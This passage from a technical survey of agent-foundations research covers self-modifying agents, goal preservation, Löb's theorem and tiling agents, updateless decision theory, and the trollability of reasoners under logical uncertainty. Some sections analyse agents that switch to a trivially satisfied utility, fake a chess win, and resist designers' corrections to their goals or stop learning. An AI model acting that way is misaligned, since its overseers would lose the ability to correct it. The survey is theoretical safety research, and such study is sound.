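\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\pi}(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{k+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\right]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q_t^{\pi}(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\right]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q_t(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{k+1}}(h')\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores everything with its current utility function $u_t$, but predicts that its current policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions even after it has replaced that policy. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ will take over.

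A chess game with two moves left shows the difference. On the first move, the agent can also type a command that fixes its utility at 1. It plays the same chess move whether or not it types the command, and that move is worth 0.5 by its original goal. On the second move, careful play is worth 0.8 by the original goal and careless play 0.1. An agent that has kept its goal plays carefully. One that has switched gets a utility of 1 from any move, so suppose it plays carelessly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three agents value the options as follows.

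| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to the easy goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.22$ | $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.90$ | Switch |
| Ignorant | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.22$ | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.22$ | Either |
| Realistic | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.22$ | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.59$ | Keep |

Any agent that switches really gets 0.59 by the original goal. Only the realistic agent predicts this.

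### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that equals 1 everywhere is optimal, because it yields $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value possible. This remains true even if the agent correctly predicts its future behavior, since it will use that same function to score whatever it predicts.

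The ignorant agent always assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it could damage itself by accident. A Mars rover of this kind could drive into a rock and wreck its computer while expecting to carry on as before. Designers who treat the agent as separate from its environment, as the basic model in the first section does, will typically build an ignorant agent.

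Under the favorable theorem, a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will later adopt only policies that act equally well by the original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. To prove this, suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent considers switching to one that would do worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so the switch would lower its expected utility. Switching to the original policy would be better, so the agent does not choose the worse one. The same reasoning applies to each later switch.

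The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. A policy it adopts may also contain terrible instructions for situations it will never reach.

Hibbard had already proved a weaker version, that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. This is true of the ignorant agent in the chess game, because keeping its goal is optimal, but switching is optimal too. To rule out switching, Hibbard had to assume that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem covers *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties.

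Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because its value function is defined as the utility it will actually obtain, measured by its original utility function. But the definition doesn't mention keeping goals, and it takes a proof to show that nothing goes wrong over an unlimited series of rewrites. The theorem also shows that designers don't need to write a punishment for self-modification into the utility function.

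The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions for the result and notes where common designs break them:

- The agent must use a model of the world to predict futures and score them with its present utility function. Model-free learners, which estimate the value of actions directly from experience, do not.
- It must predict how a modification will change its behavior. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values an action as if the agent will choose the best action at every later step, whatever it will really do.
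- The utility function must not itself favor modification. Omohundro's self-referring function violates this, and functions that the agent learns may violate it too.

Omohundro meant his argument to apply whether the system used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, and the three exceptions do not include the first two conditions. The claim that agents protect their goals is therefore qualified by the standard used here. The claim that agents switch to easy goals is also qualified, because it holds for hedonistic agents but fails for realistic ones.

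### The cost of keeping a goal

Under the theorem, a realistic agent preserves whatever utility function it starts with, even a mistaken one. If the designers try to correct a mistake in it, the agent has a reason to resist. The formal model covers only changes the agent makes itself, but the same reasoning extends to changes from outside. In the toy universe of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a simulated agent has an incentive to block physical processes that would corrupt its reward function and to avoid creating successors with materially different ones.

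Everitt and colleagues point out two more problems. If the designers intend the agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value, the agent may prefer to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run. Ring and Orseau describe a similar failure in an agent whose only goal is to preserve its original code. In one environment, a certain action makes the code vanish for one step. The agent eventually stops trying that action, so it would not find out if the danger had passed.

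The theorem also doesn't rule out the forged inputs from the previous section, so the chess agent might still hack the chess program to fake a win.

### Agents that make mistakes

A realistic agent is safe from drift because it never picks a worse successor. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask what happens if it sometimes does. They consider four imperfections: the agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about what it will observe next, or discount the future too heavily.

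They measure the loss at step $t$ as the future utility that the agent fails to collect from then on, discounted back to step $t$. The largest possible loss is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the error and $\gamma_*$ is the correct discount factor. The examples use $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example | Grows with time? |
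|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to $\varepsilon$ below the best in total value | $\min\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 | Yes |
| Utility wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 out of 10 | No |
| Probabilities of the next observation wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma}-\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | About 1.7 out of 10 | No |
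| Discount factor $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma_*$ | About $\dfrac{2\gamma_*^{k}-1}{1-\gamma_*}$, where $\gamma^k=\tfrac12$ | About 87 out of 100 if $\gamma_*=0.99$ | No |

The last formula is an approximation for discount factors near 1, and it includes a minus sign missing from the paper's version. Its example shows that a loss can be enormous even if it doesn't grow.

Errors of choice can grow because of discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a total loss of $\varepsilon$ at the start can tolerate a later loss of up to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. Tětek and colleagues use a chain of policies, each handing over to the next, to show that the later loss can nearly reach this bound. In the table's example, the first 66 policies act perfectly and all later policies fail completely, yet the total loss measured from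 step 1 is less than 0.01.

The bound also applies to an average over what the agent might observe. An agent with the same small error can adopt a successor that fails forever after a one-in-a-thousand observation, because the expected loss is again below 0.01.

The other three imperfections differ because the agent still optimizes perfectly, but with the wrong information. The goal-preservation theorem applies to its slightly wrong utility function, so its later selves are no more wrong than the first, and the bounds are the same with or without self-modification. If an agent has several imperfections that include errors of choice, the losses can grow.

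Self-modification does not fully explain the growth. A fixed policy that acts well for 66 steps and badly ever after would also pass the same test at step 1. An agent that cannot rewrite itself stays within $\varepsilon$ only if it meets that standard again at every step, as it would if it kept planning with an equally good planner. Self-modification can remove this protection because the agent may replace the planner.

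Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero recovers the theorem about realistic agents, with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues say the theorem holds only "almost surely", meaning that it could fail on histories with probability zero, but no finite history that the agent's own choices can produce has probability zero. This is because both papers assume finitely many possible observations, each with a positive probability at every step.

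These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will deteriorate so badly. They assume unlimited self-modification and no human correction, and they bound the errors without modeling how often large ones occur. The growth also matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent's discounting implies. This is realistic, since designers may give the agent a discount rate only to make planning easier.

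Omohundro expected self-modifying systems to study themselves in detail and deliberate carefully before changing anything. In the model of Tětek and colleagues, this deliberation is subject to the same error as any other choice. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its own errors would modify itself less. Checking each rewrite first is also difficult, whether the agent must approve its successor by proof or use a test that accepts every improvement and nothing else.

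In the chess game, the realistic agent's margin for keeping its goal is $1.22-0.59=0.63$, so an error of 0.01 could not make it switch. If the careless move were 41 steps ahead instead of one, the discounted loss would be only $0.7\times0.9^{41}\approx0.009$, and the same agent could accept the switch. The hedonistic agent switches at once even if it never makes an error. Which informal claim is true of an agent therefore depends first on how it evaluates its future self. Errors of choice matter only if the agent judges the future by its present goal. Such an agent is sure to keep its goal if it never makes errors, but may lose it if it does.

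## Can a proof-based agent trust its successor?

The realistic agent in the previous section keeps its goal because it predicts exactly what its rewritten self will do. Such predictions are hard to make about a more capable successor. An agent that could predict every move of a better chess player could play just as well itself. The agent therefore has to judge such a successor by general facts about how the successor makes decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

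Proof seems well suited to judging a successor, because one proof can cover cases that nobody has examined individually. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The informal claim is that the agent cannot approve this successor, only a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 draft. The post announcing it, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduces "tiling" agents "whose decision systems will approve the construction of highly similar agents", so one design repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward tiling design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

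### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal system for arithmetic, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". Since numbers can encode proofs, $\Box P$ is itself a statement about numbers, and $T$ can be used to reason about it.

A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. If $T$ is sound, then $\Box P \to P$ ("if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$") is true for every $P$. But $T$ cannot prove all of these statements, because by Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$ only if it also proves $P$. When $P$ is "0 = 1", this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

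The proof relies on three facts about provability. Whatever $T$ proves, it also proves to be provable. $T$ can combine provable statements, so $\Box(P\to Q)$ and $\Box P$ together give $\Box Q$. And $T$ proves $\Box P \to \Box\Box P$. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences also supplies a sentence $L$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box L \to P$. In words, $L$ means "if I am provable, then $P$". Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$, and reason inside $T$:

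1. Suppose $\Box L$. By the meaning of $L$, it follows that $\Box(\Box L \to P)$.
2. From $\Box L$ we also get $\Box\Box L$.
3. Combining these gives $\Box P$, and the assumption $\Box P \to P$ then gives $P$.
4. So $\Box L \to P$. But this is what $L$ means, so $T$ has proved $L$.
5. Since $T$ has proved $L$, it also proves $\Box L$. With step 4, it proves $P$.

### The obstacle, step by step

An agent with goal $G$ takes an action $b$ only if the system $T$ proves $b \to G$, meaning "if I do $b$, the goal is achieved". Its proposed successor uses the same rule and also relies on proofs in $T$.

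1. To build the successor, the agent needs a proof in $T$ that doing so achieves $G$.
2. It knows that the successor will do $b$ only if $T$ proves $b \to G$, but not which $b$ the successor will choose.
3. It must therefore get from "$T$ proves $b \to G$" to "$b \to G$" for every action $b$ the successor might take.
4. So $T$ must prove $\Box(b\to G)\to(b\to G)$ for every such $b$.
5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then already prove $b \to G$ for every $b$, including actions that would ruin the goal.

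No sound system can prove its own soundness, so the agent cannot approve the successor. It can still approve a machine if it has checked every possible decision the machine could make, but that violates the Vingean principle. Requiring a safety proof for each modification does not remove the obstacle, because the derivation of the obstacle starts from that requirement.

### Endless chains and the procrastination paradox

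One workaround is to give the successor a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ plus axioms stating that $T_k$ is sound. An agent using $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, and so on down to an agent using $T_0$, which can't approve another successor of this kind. Starting at a higher level allows more generations, but still only finitely many. Even an agent whose system contains all the $T_k$, and which can therefore approve a successor at any level, must pick a particular level, say the millionth, and each later successor must use a lower one. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, although it is supposed to be more capable.

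Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless chain of systems $S_1, S_2, S_3, \ldots$ that each prove the next one sound. Giving each system an axiom that the next is sound makes all of them contradictory, so they added a condition. In one version, the axiom of $S_n$ is that $S_{n+1}$ is sound if no number up to $n$ encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. A computer can check this condition for any particular $n$, and if set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the check always succeeds. Every agent can then approve the next. The systems avoid contradiction because none of them can rule out that the check fails at some enormous $n$, where the chain would stop.

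This much self-trust creates the opposite problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a series of agents wants one of them to press a button, no matter when. Each agent must press it unless it can prove that a later agent will. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Since the first agent's system proves that the second's is sound, the first concludes that someone will press the button either way, so it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

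All the agents on the endless chain behave like this. Their systems are consistent, but each proves the false statement that someone will press the button. This statement is consistent with everything else they prove because they cannot rule out a distant last agent who trusts nobody and has to press. A more cautious chain, in which each system proves only that the next is *consistent*, can be sound. But consistency supports only goals of the form "this never happens", not "this happens eventually".

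Real agents do not have infinitely many successors, and a deadline removes the paradox, although the agents may still wait until the last moment to press the button. A maximizer that discounts the future would not procrastinate, because at a discount factor of 0.9, pressing now is worth 1 and pressing later is worth at most 0.9. The paradox requires an agent that accepts any proof of eventual success and never compares plans.

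Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* avoids both the descent and the procrastination by using a single system throughout. The system includes a constant, $K$, that stands for an unspecified whole number. Under its axioms, if the system proves a statement about $K$ and $K$ is above zero, the statement holds for $K-1$. An agent acts on a proof that nothing will go wrong for $K$ steps. Its successor has the same kind of proof, from which the agent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for $K-1$ steps after its own, which makes $K$ steps in total. No agent can put off pressing the button, because "someone will press it within $K$ steps" must hold even if $K$ is zero.

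The agent still does not fully trust itself. If it finds that an exact copy of itself has proved a statement about $K$, it may conclude only that the statement holds for $K-1$. From outside, we can see that whatever the system proves about $K$ is true of every whole number, but the agent cannot infer this from the existence of a proof.

### Trust in probabilities

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and in 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that it does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reported a "loophole" in a related result, Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found the loophole by replacing "true" with "has probability $p$".

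They proved that there is a way of assigning a probability $\mathbb{P}$ to every sentence, including sentences about $\mathbb{P}$ itself, such that for all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{if } a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b,\ \text{ then }\ \mathbb{P}(\text{“}a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b\text{”})=1.$$

A reasoner with these probabilities knows its own degree of belief in $\varphi$ to any desired accuracy, though perhaps not exactly. This imprecision avoids the paradox. Let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of $G$ is less than 1". If the probability of $G$ were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and hence certain of $G$, so the probability would be 1, a contradiction. The probability is therefore 1, and $G$ is false. Because the reasoner is certain of $G$, it wrongly believes that its probability for $G$ is below 1, but it cannot name any amount by which the probability is below 1.

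The same sentence shows that the reasoner can't be certain that its probabilities obey the displayed principle, even though they do. If it were certain of this, then because it is already certain that $\mathbb{P}(G)$ is below 1, it would also have to be certain that $\mathbb{P}(G)$ equals 1, which is a contradiction.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no practical way to compute them. The proof also covers only beliefs, not decisions, so it does not show that an agent with these beliefs would approve its successor. Logical induction, a later computable method, lets a reasoner learn to trust its own future beliefs, but it also needs a decision rule before it can answer questions about successors.

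### Proving that proofs will exist

Proof-based agents have a simpler solution than probability if they look for a different proof. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) considers a program that will be asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program, $Y$, as its successor. The designer wants the program and all its later successors to accept the chocolate. Call a program *good* if every program in every chain of accepted successors starting with it takes the chocolate. The natural design takes the chocolate when offered it, and accepts $Y$ exactly when $T$ proves that $Y$ is good.

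To accept a copy of itself, this program needs a proof that every $Y$ it accepts is good, that is, $\Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)\to\mathrm{good}(Y)$ for every $Y$. Suppose $Y$ is a program that refuses chocolate. This $Y$ is plainly not good, so proving the statement in $T$ would mean proving in $T$ that $T$ never proves $\mathrm{good}(Y)$. By Löb's theorem, only an inconsistent $T$ can prove that.

Payor changes the definition. A program is now good* if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good*:

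$$\mathrm{good}^*(X)\leftrightarrow X\text{ takes chocolate and, for every }Y\text{ it accepts},\ \Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y).$$

The definition refers to itself only inside the box, which Gödel's method allows. The new program accepts $Y$ exactly when $T$ proves $\mathrm{good}^*(Y)$. To accept its copy, it must prove $\Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y)\to\Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y)$ for every $Y$, which is trivially true. The program no longer has to prove in advance that all future proofs will be correct, only that each successor will come with a proof.

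The new program accepts every successor the old one did, as well as the old program itself. The argument for this uses Löb's theorem, which now helps the agent. One commenter worried that a self-referring definition might have many solutions, so that two agents using different solutions would distrust each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

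Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. The new program rejects a successor that requires a proof that a proof exists, because accepting it would require $T$ to prove $\Box\Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y)\to\Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y)$, which $T$ cannot do in general. More importantly, good* is a weaker guarantee than good. We can conclude that the whole line takes the chocolate only if we assume that $T$ is sound, which the program never proves, so it hands over to its successor without establishing what the original agent had to establish.

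The method also depends on the type of goal. Every program in the line has to take the chocolate, so postponing does not help. For the button, we could call a program good* if it presses the button or hands over to a program that is provably good*. If a program never presses the button and always hands over to its own copy, then good* is equivalent to $\Box\,\mathrm{good}^*$ for that program, so $T$ proves $\Box\,\mathrm{good}^*\to\mathrm{good}^*$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves that the program is good*, so it passes the test without ever pressing the button.

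### A maximizer that does not want to rewrite itself

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport drop proof as the standard for action and have their agents maximize expected utility. An agent trusts its later self if it doesn't strictly prefer to modify it. The agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

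One puzzle shows why this matters for self-modification. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$10. On tails it pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $\frac12(-10)+\frac12(100)=45$ dollars. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, since paying is now a pure loss. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. A UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

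UDT 1.1, one of two versions of the theory, chooses a complete policy, with one response for every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that utility depends only on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. Under that assumption, any policy that includes self-modification has the same utility as one that produces the same behavior without it. We learn little about trust from the theorem, because the agent makes all its choices at once and has no later self to judge.

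UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, while uncertain about its others, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, without remembering the first press. It gets \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns a probability above 2/3 to its other press being red, it presses red, and it may do so both times. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself. A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues first do this by assuming that if one policy is at least as good as another, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it more or less amounts to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

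Their main theorem replaces it with five assumptions about the agent and its situation.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewriting action changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force a further rewrite |
| Fine-grained fairness | Rewriting is worth the same as pretending to rewrite while already having the new response |
| Faith in joint argmax | Knowing only that the other response will be the one its calculation ranks best, the agent expects at least the value of the best pair of actions |
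| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the best response to the other observation, judged alone, is also the best one when paired with its best ordinary action now |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions result |

Let $m$ be an action that rewrites the agent so that it gives response $r$ to another observation, and let $\hat m$ be the same action without the rewrite. Below, $a$ is any ordinary action the agent could take now and $a'$ any response to the other observation. The proof is a chain of comparisons:

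$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[u\mid m] &= \mathbb{E}[u\mid \hat m,\,r] && \text{fairness}\\
&\le \max_{a,\,a'}\mathbb{E}[u\mid a,\,a'] && \text{the best pair is at least as good}\\
&\le \max_a \mathbb{E}[u\mid a,\ \text{other response is from the best pair}] && \text{faith}\\
&= \max_a \mathbb{E}[u\mid a,\ \text{other response follows UDT 1.0}] && \text{coordination}\\
&= \max_a \mathbb{E}[u\mid a] && \text{knowledge of procedure}
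\end{aligned}$$

So rewriting is never better than the best ordinary action. The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing what its other response will be.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. Suppose the agent expects a value of 0.8 if its later response is $A$ and 0.3 if it is $B$, but only 0.6 if the response is "whatever I calculate to be best", because it thinks it may miscalculate. It then expects to gain 0.2 by forcing itself to do $A$. The assumption rules out such self-doubt, though a limited reasoner may have good reason to doubt itself. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, which again raises the problem of self-reference that Christiano and colleagues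 studied.

In 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allowed for such errors. If the agent's expectation falls short of the best pair by at most $\varepsilon$, it prefers a rewrite by at most $\varepsilon$. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the paper proves that the average shortfall tends to zero. Large errors can still continue forever, for instance at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single error matters if a rewrite is permanent. The result also keeps the limits on self-modification and adds structural assumptions, including that the agent's truly best action is not a rewrite, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A further version replaces the assumptions about which actions are best with a requirement that the agent keep exploring, but a self-modifying agent may have reason to stop itself from exploring.

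In discussions of this research, Demski has explained the move away from Löb's theorem by saying that probabilistic results seem strong enough and need less suspicious-looking devices, and that maximizing expected value describes an agent better. Demski also thinks it is a mistake to demand a proof that every action is safe, and that it is better to prove that the whole system has certain safety properties and will keep them, under assumptions as reasonable as possible. The next step would be to check what happens when those assumptions are only roughly true. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

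### How much of the claim survives

The claim that an agent acting only on proof cannot approve an equally strong successor is true only for some such agents. The derivation is correct if the agent must prove, in the system it shares with its successor, that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. Fallenstein's and Payor's agents also act only on proof, but they can approve exact copies of themselves because they prove something slightly different, which the original derivation did not rule out.

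Self-improvement does not require proofs, which refutes the broader claim in many discussions that the obstacle limits self-improvement in general. The realistic agent in the previous section adopts new policies without consulting a proof system. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review existing programs that rewrite their own prompts, memory, weights or code, and find that these programs use statistical estimates and tests on outside benchmarks in place of the Gödel machine's proofs. Löb's theorem does not restrict a program that accepts a new version because it scored higher on a test.

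A better argument for taking the obstacle seriously is that tests may not give enough confidence. If a system rewrites itself a billion times and each rewrite has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal error, its chance of surviving is about 37%. No practical amount of testing could show that the risk per rewrite is that low, whereas a proof might. A commenter on Payor's post suggested letting the permitted risk shrink with each generation. If it starts at 0.5% and halves every time, the total stays below 1% however long the chain is. Payor agreed that a realistic system may need probabilities of this kind but asked what would justify trusting them.

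## Can a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics be steered by choosing which proofs it sees?

An agent that uses probabilities where it has no proof needs them for mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit should presumably give this claim a probability of about 10%. But if the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, whatever a statement implies is at least as probable as the statement, so the claim about π must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, its probability must be 0. The theory assumes *logical omniscience*, which means that the reasoner already knows every consequence of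 what it believes. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

An obvious repair is to require only *propositional coherence*. The reasoner's probabilities must respect "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check with truth tables, but they need not respect implications that nobody has proved yet. The reasoner then treats each new theorem as evidence and updates on it by Bayes' rule. We might hope that its beliefs would settle as the proofs accumulate.

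### Trolling with true proofs

Abram Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that the beliefs of such a reasoner need not settle. Someone who chooses which proofs it sees, and never shows it a false one, can push its belief in a statement up and down forever. Demski calls this trolling. The simplest version of the theorem, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, covers every reasoner that meets three conditions:

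- A program can calculate its probability $P(s)$ for any sentence $s$.
- Its probabilities are propositionally coherent.
- It gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, a probability of 0.

When the reasoner sees a proof of $s$, it discards every possibility in which $s$ is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

Let $x$ be a sentence the reasoner is uncertain about. To lower its belief in $x$, the troll looks for a theorem $t$ with $P(t\mid x)\le\frac12$. Since $t$ is provable, so is "$x$ implies $t$". The troll proves the implication to the reasoner without revealing that $t$ is provable. If $P(x)$ and $P(t\mid x)$ are both 0.5, one round goes as follows.

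| Possibility | Before | After a proof of "$x$ implies $t$" |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $t$ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| $x$ and not $t$ | 0.25 | 0 |
| not $x$ | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The odds of $x$ have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2. If each further round also halves them, they reach 1:1,024 after ten rounds in total, a probability of about 0.1%. To raise the probability again, the troll picks a refutable sentence $c$ that the reasoner would find at least 50% likely if $x$ were false, and proves "$c$ implies $x$". This removes the possibilities in which $c$ is true and $x$ is false, so the odds at least double. Twenty rounds of doubling raise the probability of $x$ from 0.1% to 99.9%.

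The troll can always find a suitable $t$, because no program can separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Suppose a program $S$ always halted, and output "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. As with the halting problem, we could write a program $D$ that runs $S$ on the sentence "$D$ outputs 0", then outputs 1 if $S$ outputs "yes" and 0 if $S$ outputs "no". Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any finished computation, so it would refute the sentence after a "yes" and prove it after a "no", and $S$ would be wrong either way. Now suppose that $P(t\mid x)$ were above ½ for every theorem $t$. It would be below ½ for every refutable sentence, whose negation is a theorem. Comparing $P(s\mid x)$ with ½ would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible. If a program can only approximate the probabilities, the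 argument still works with ⅔ in place of ½, and each round cuts the odds by at least a third.

The trick depends on the troll withholding some proofs. Suppose the reasoner in the table had split "not $x$" evenly between $t$ and not $t$. If it then sees a proof of $t$, its belief in $x$ returns to 0.5. But a reasoner that has updated on a theorem still meets all three conditions, so the troll can look for another $t$. If $x$ has a proof or a refutation, the manipulation ends when the reasoner sees it, though the reasoner may be confidently wrong until then. For some sentences the manipulation never ends. If every sentence eventually reached a probability of 0 or 1, we could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by waiting to see which value each reached, and no algorithm can do that.

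In Demski's main version, the reasoner updates on the fact that $s$ is *provable* instead of on $s$, and assumes that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. Demski had argued that an agent planning ahead for a possible proof would want its later self to update this way, and would otherwise have a reason to rewrite itself. Updating this way leaves the troll fewer sentences to exploit, because it can lower belief in $x$ only while the reasoner is unsure whether $x$ is refutable, and raise it only while the reasoner is unsure whether $x$ is provable. For some sentences the reasoner stays unsure about both forever, so the troll can still move its beliefs up and down endlessly. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later called this model of limited reasoning "highly questionable", partly because of the trolling theorem.

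Human mathematicians make similar updates. The axiom of choice, a basic assumption of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a solid ball is cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably believe the axiom less. Demski worried less about hostile trolls than about reasoners misleading themselves through the order they look for proofs in. In a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where its information came from. For example, we would draw different conclusions about the colors in a ball pit if we knew that somebody was choosing which balls to show us.

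### A reasoner that remembers the order

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a reasoner that nobody can troll in this way, and Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The reasoner's prior is built by supposing that nature announces true sentences one at a time, drawing each at random from a fixed distribution $\mu$ that gives every sentence positive probability. If truth tables show that a draw contradicts the earlier announcements, nature draws again. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever appears in this infinite sequence.

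When the reasoner sees a proof of $s$, it updates on the fact that $s$ was, say, the seventh sentence announced. It then expects the random draws to resume, whatever has happened so far. As long as the announcements have not settled $s$, either $s$ or its negation could come next, so

$$\mu(s)\;\le\;P(s)\;\le\;1-\mu(\text{not } s).$$

No sequence of proofs can push the belief outside these limits.

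The same ten-round attack shows the difference. Suppose $\mu$ divides nearly all its weight equally among 22 sentences: $x$, ten theorems $t_1,\ldots,t_{10}$, and the negations of these eleven. Belief in $x$ starts at ½. The troll proves that $x$ implies each of the ten theorems. A reasoner with this prior that updates only on the *truth* of the implications ends with a belief in $x$ of 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. Eisenstat's reasoner ends at about 9%, because $x$ is still as likely as any other sentence to be drawn next, and drawing it would settle $x$ as true.

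The belief also converges, whatever the order of the proofs. For any sentence $x$, we can choose a large finite set of undecided sentences such that the imagined draws will almost certainly settle $x$ before they leave the set. After some finite time, the reasoner has seen every logical relation within the set that it will ever see. Later proofs can connect $x$ only to sentences outside the set, which the draws are unlikely to reach before settling $x$, so these proofs barely change the belief. The limit depends on which sentences nature announces but not on their order. If nature eventually announces every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the final beliefs are fully coherent, even though the reasoner only checks truth tables.

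Demski had traced the problem to combining computable probabilities with Bayesian updating. Eisenstat's reasoner still uses Bayesian updating, and its probabilities are computable in the sense that a program can approximate them to any desired accuracy. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* contrasts this with an earlier prior of Demski's, which is only limit computable because it relies on an oracle for the halting problem. Eisenstat instead drops the assumption that a proof tells the reasoner only that a sentence is true or provable. The claim that all mathematicians are trollable must therefore be narrowed to computable reasoners that ignore when they learned each theorem.

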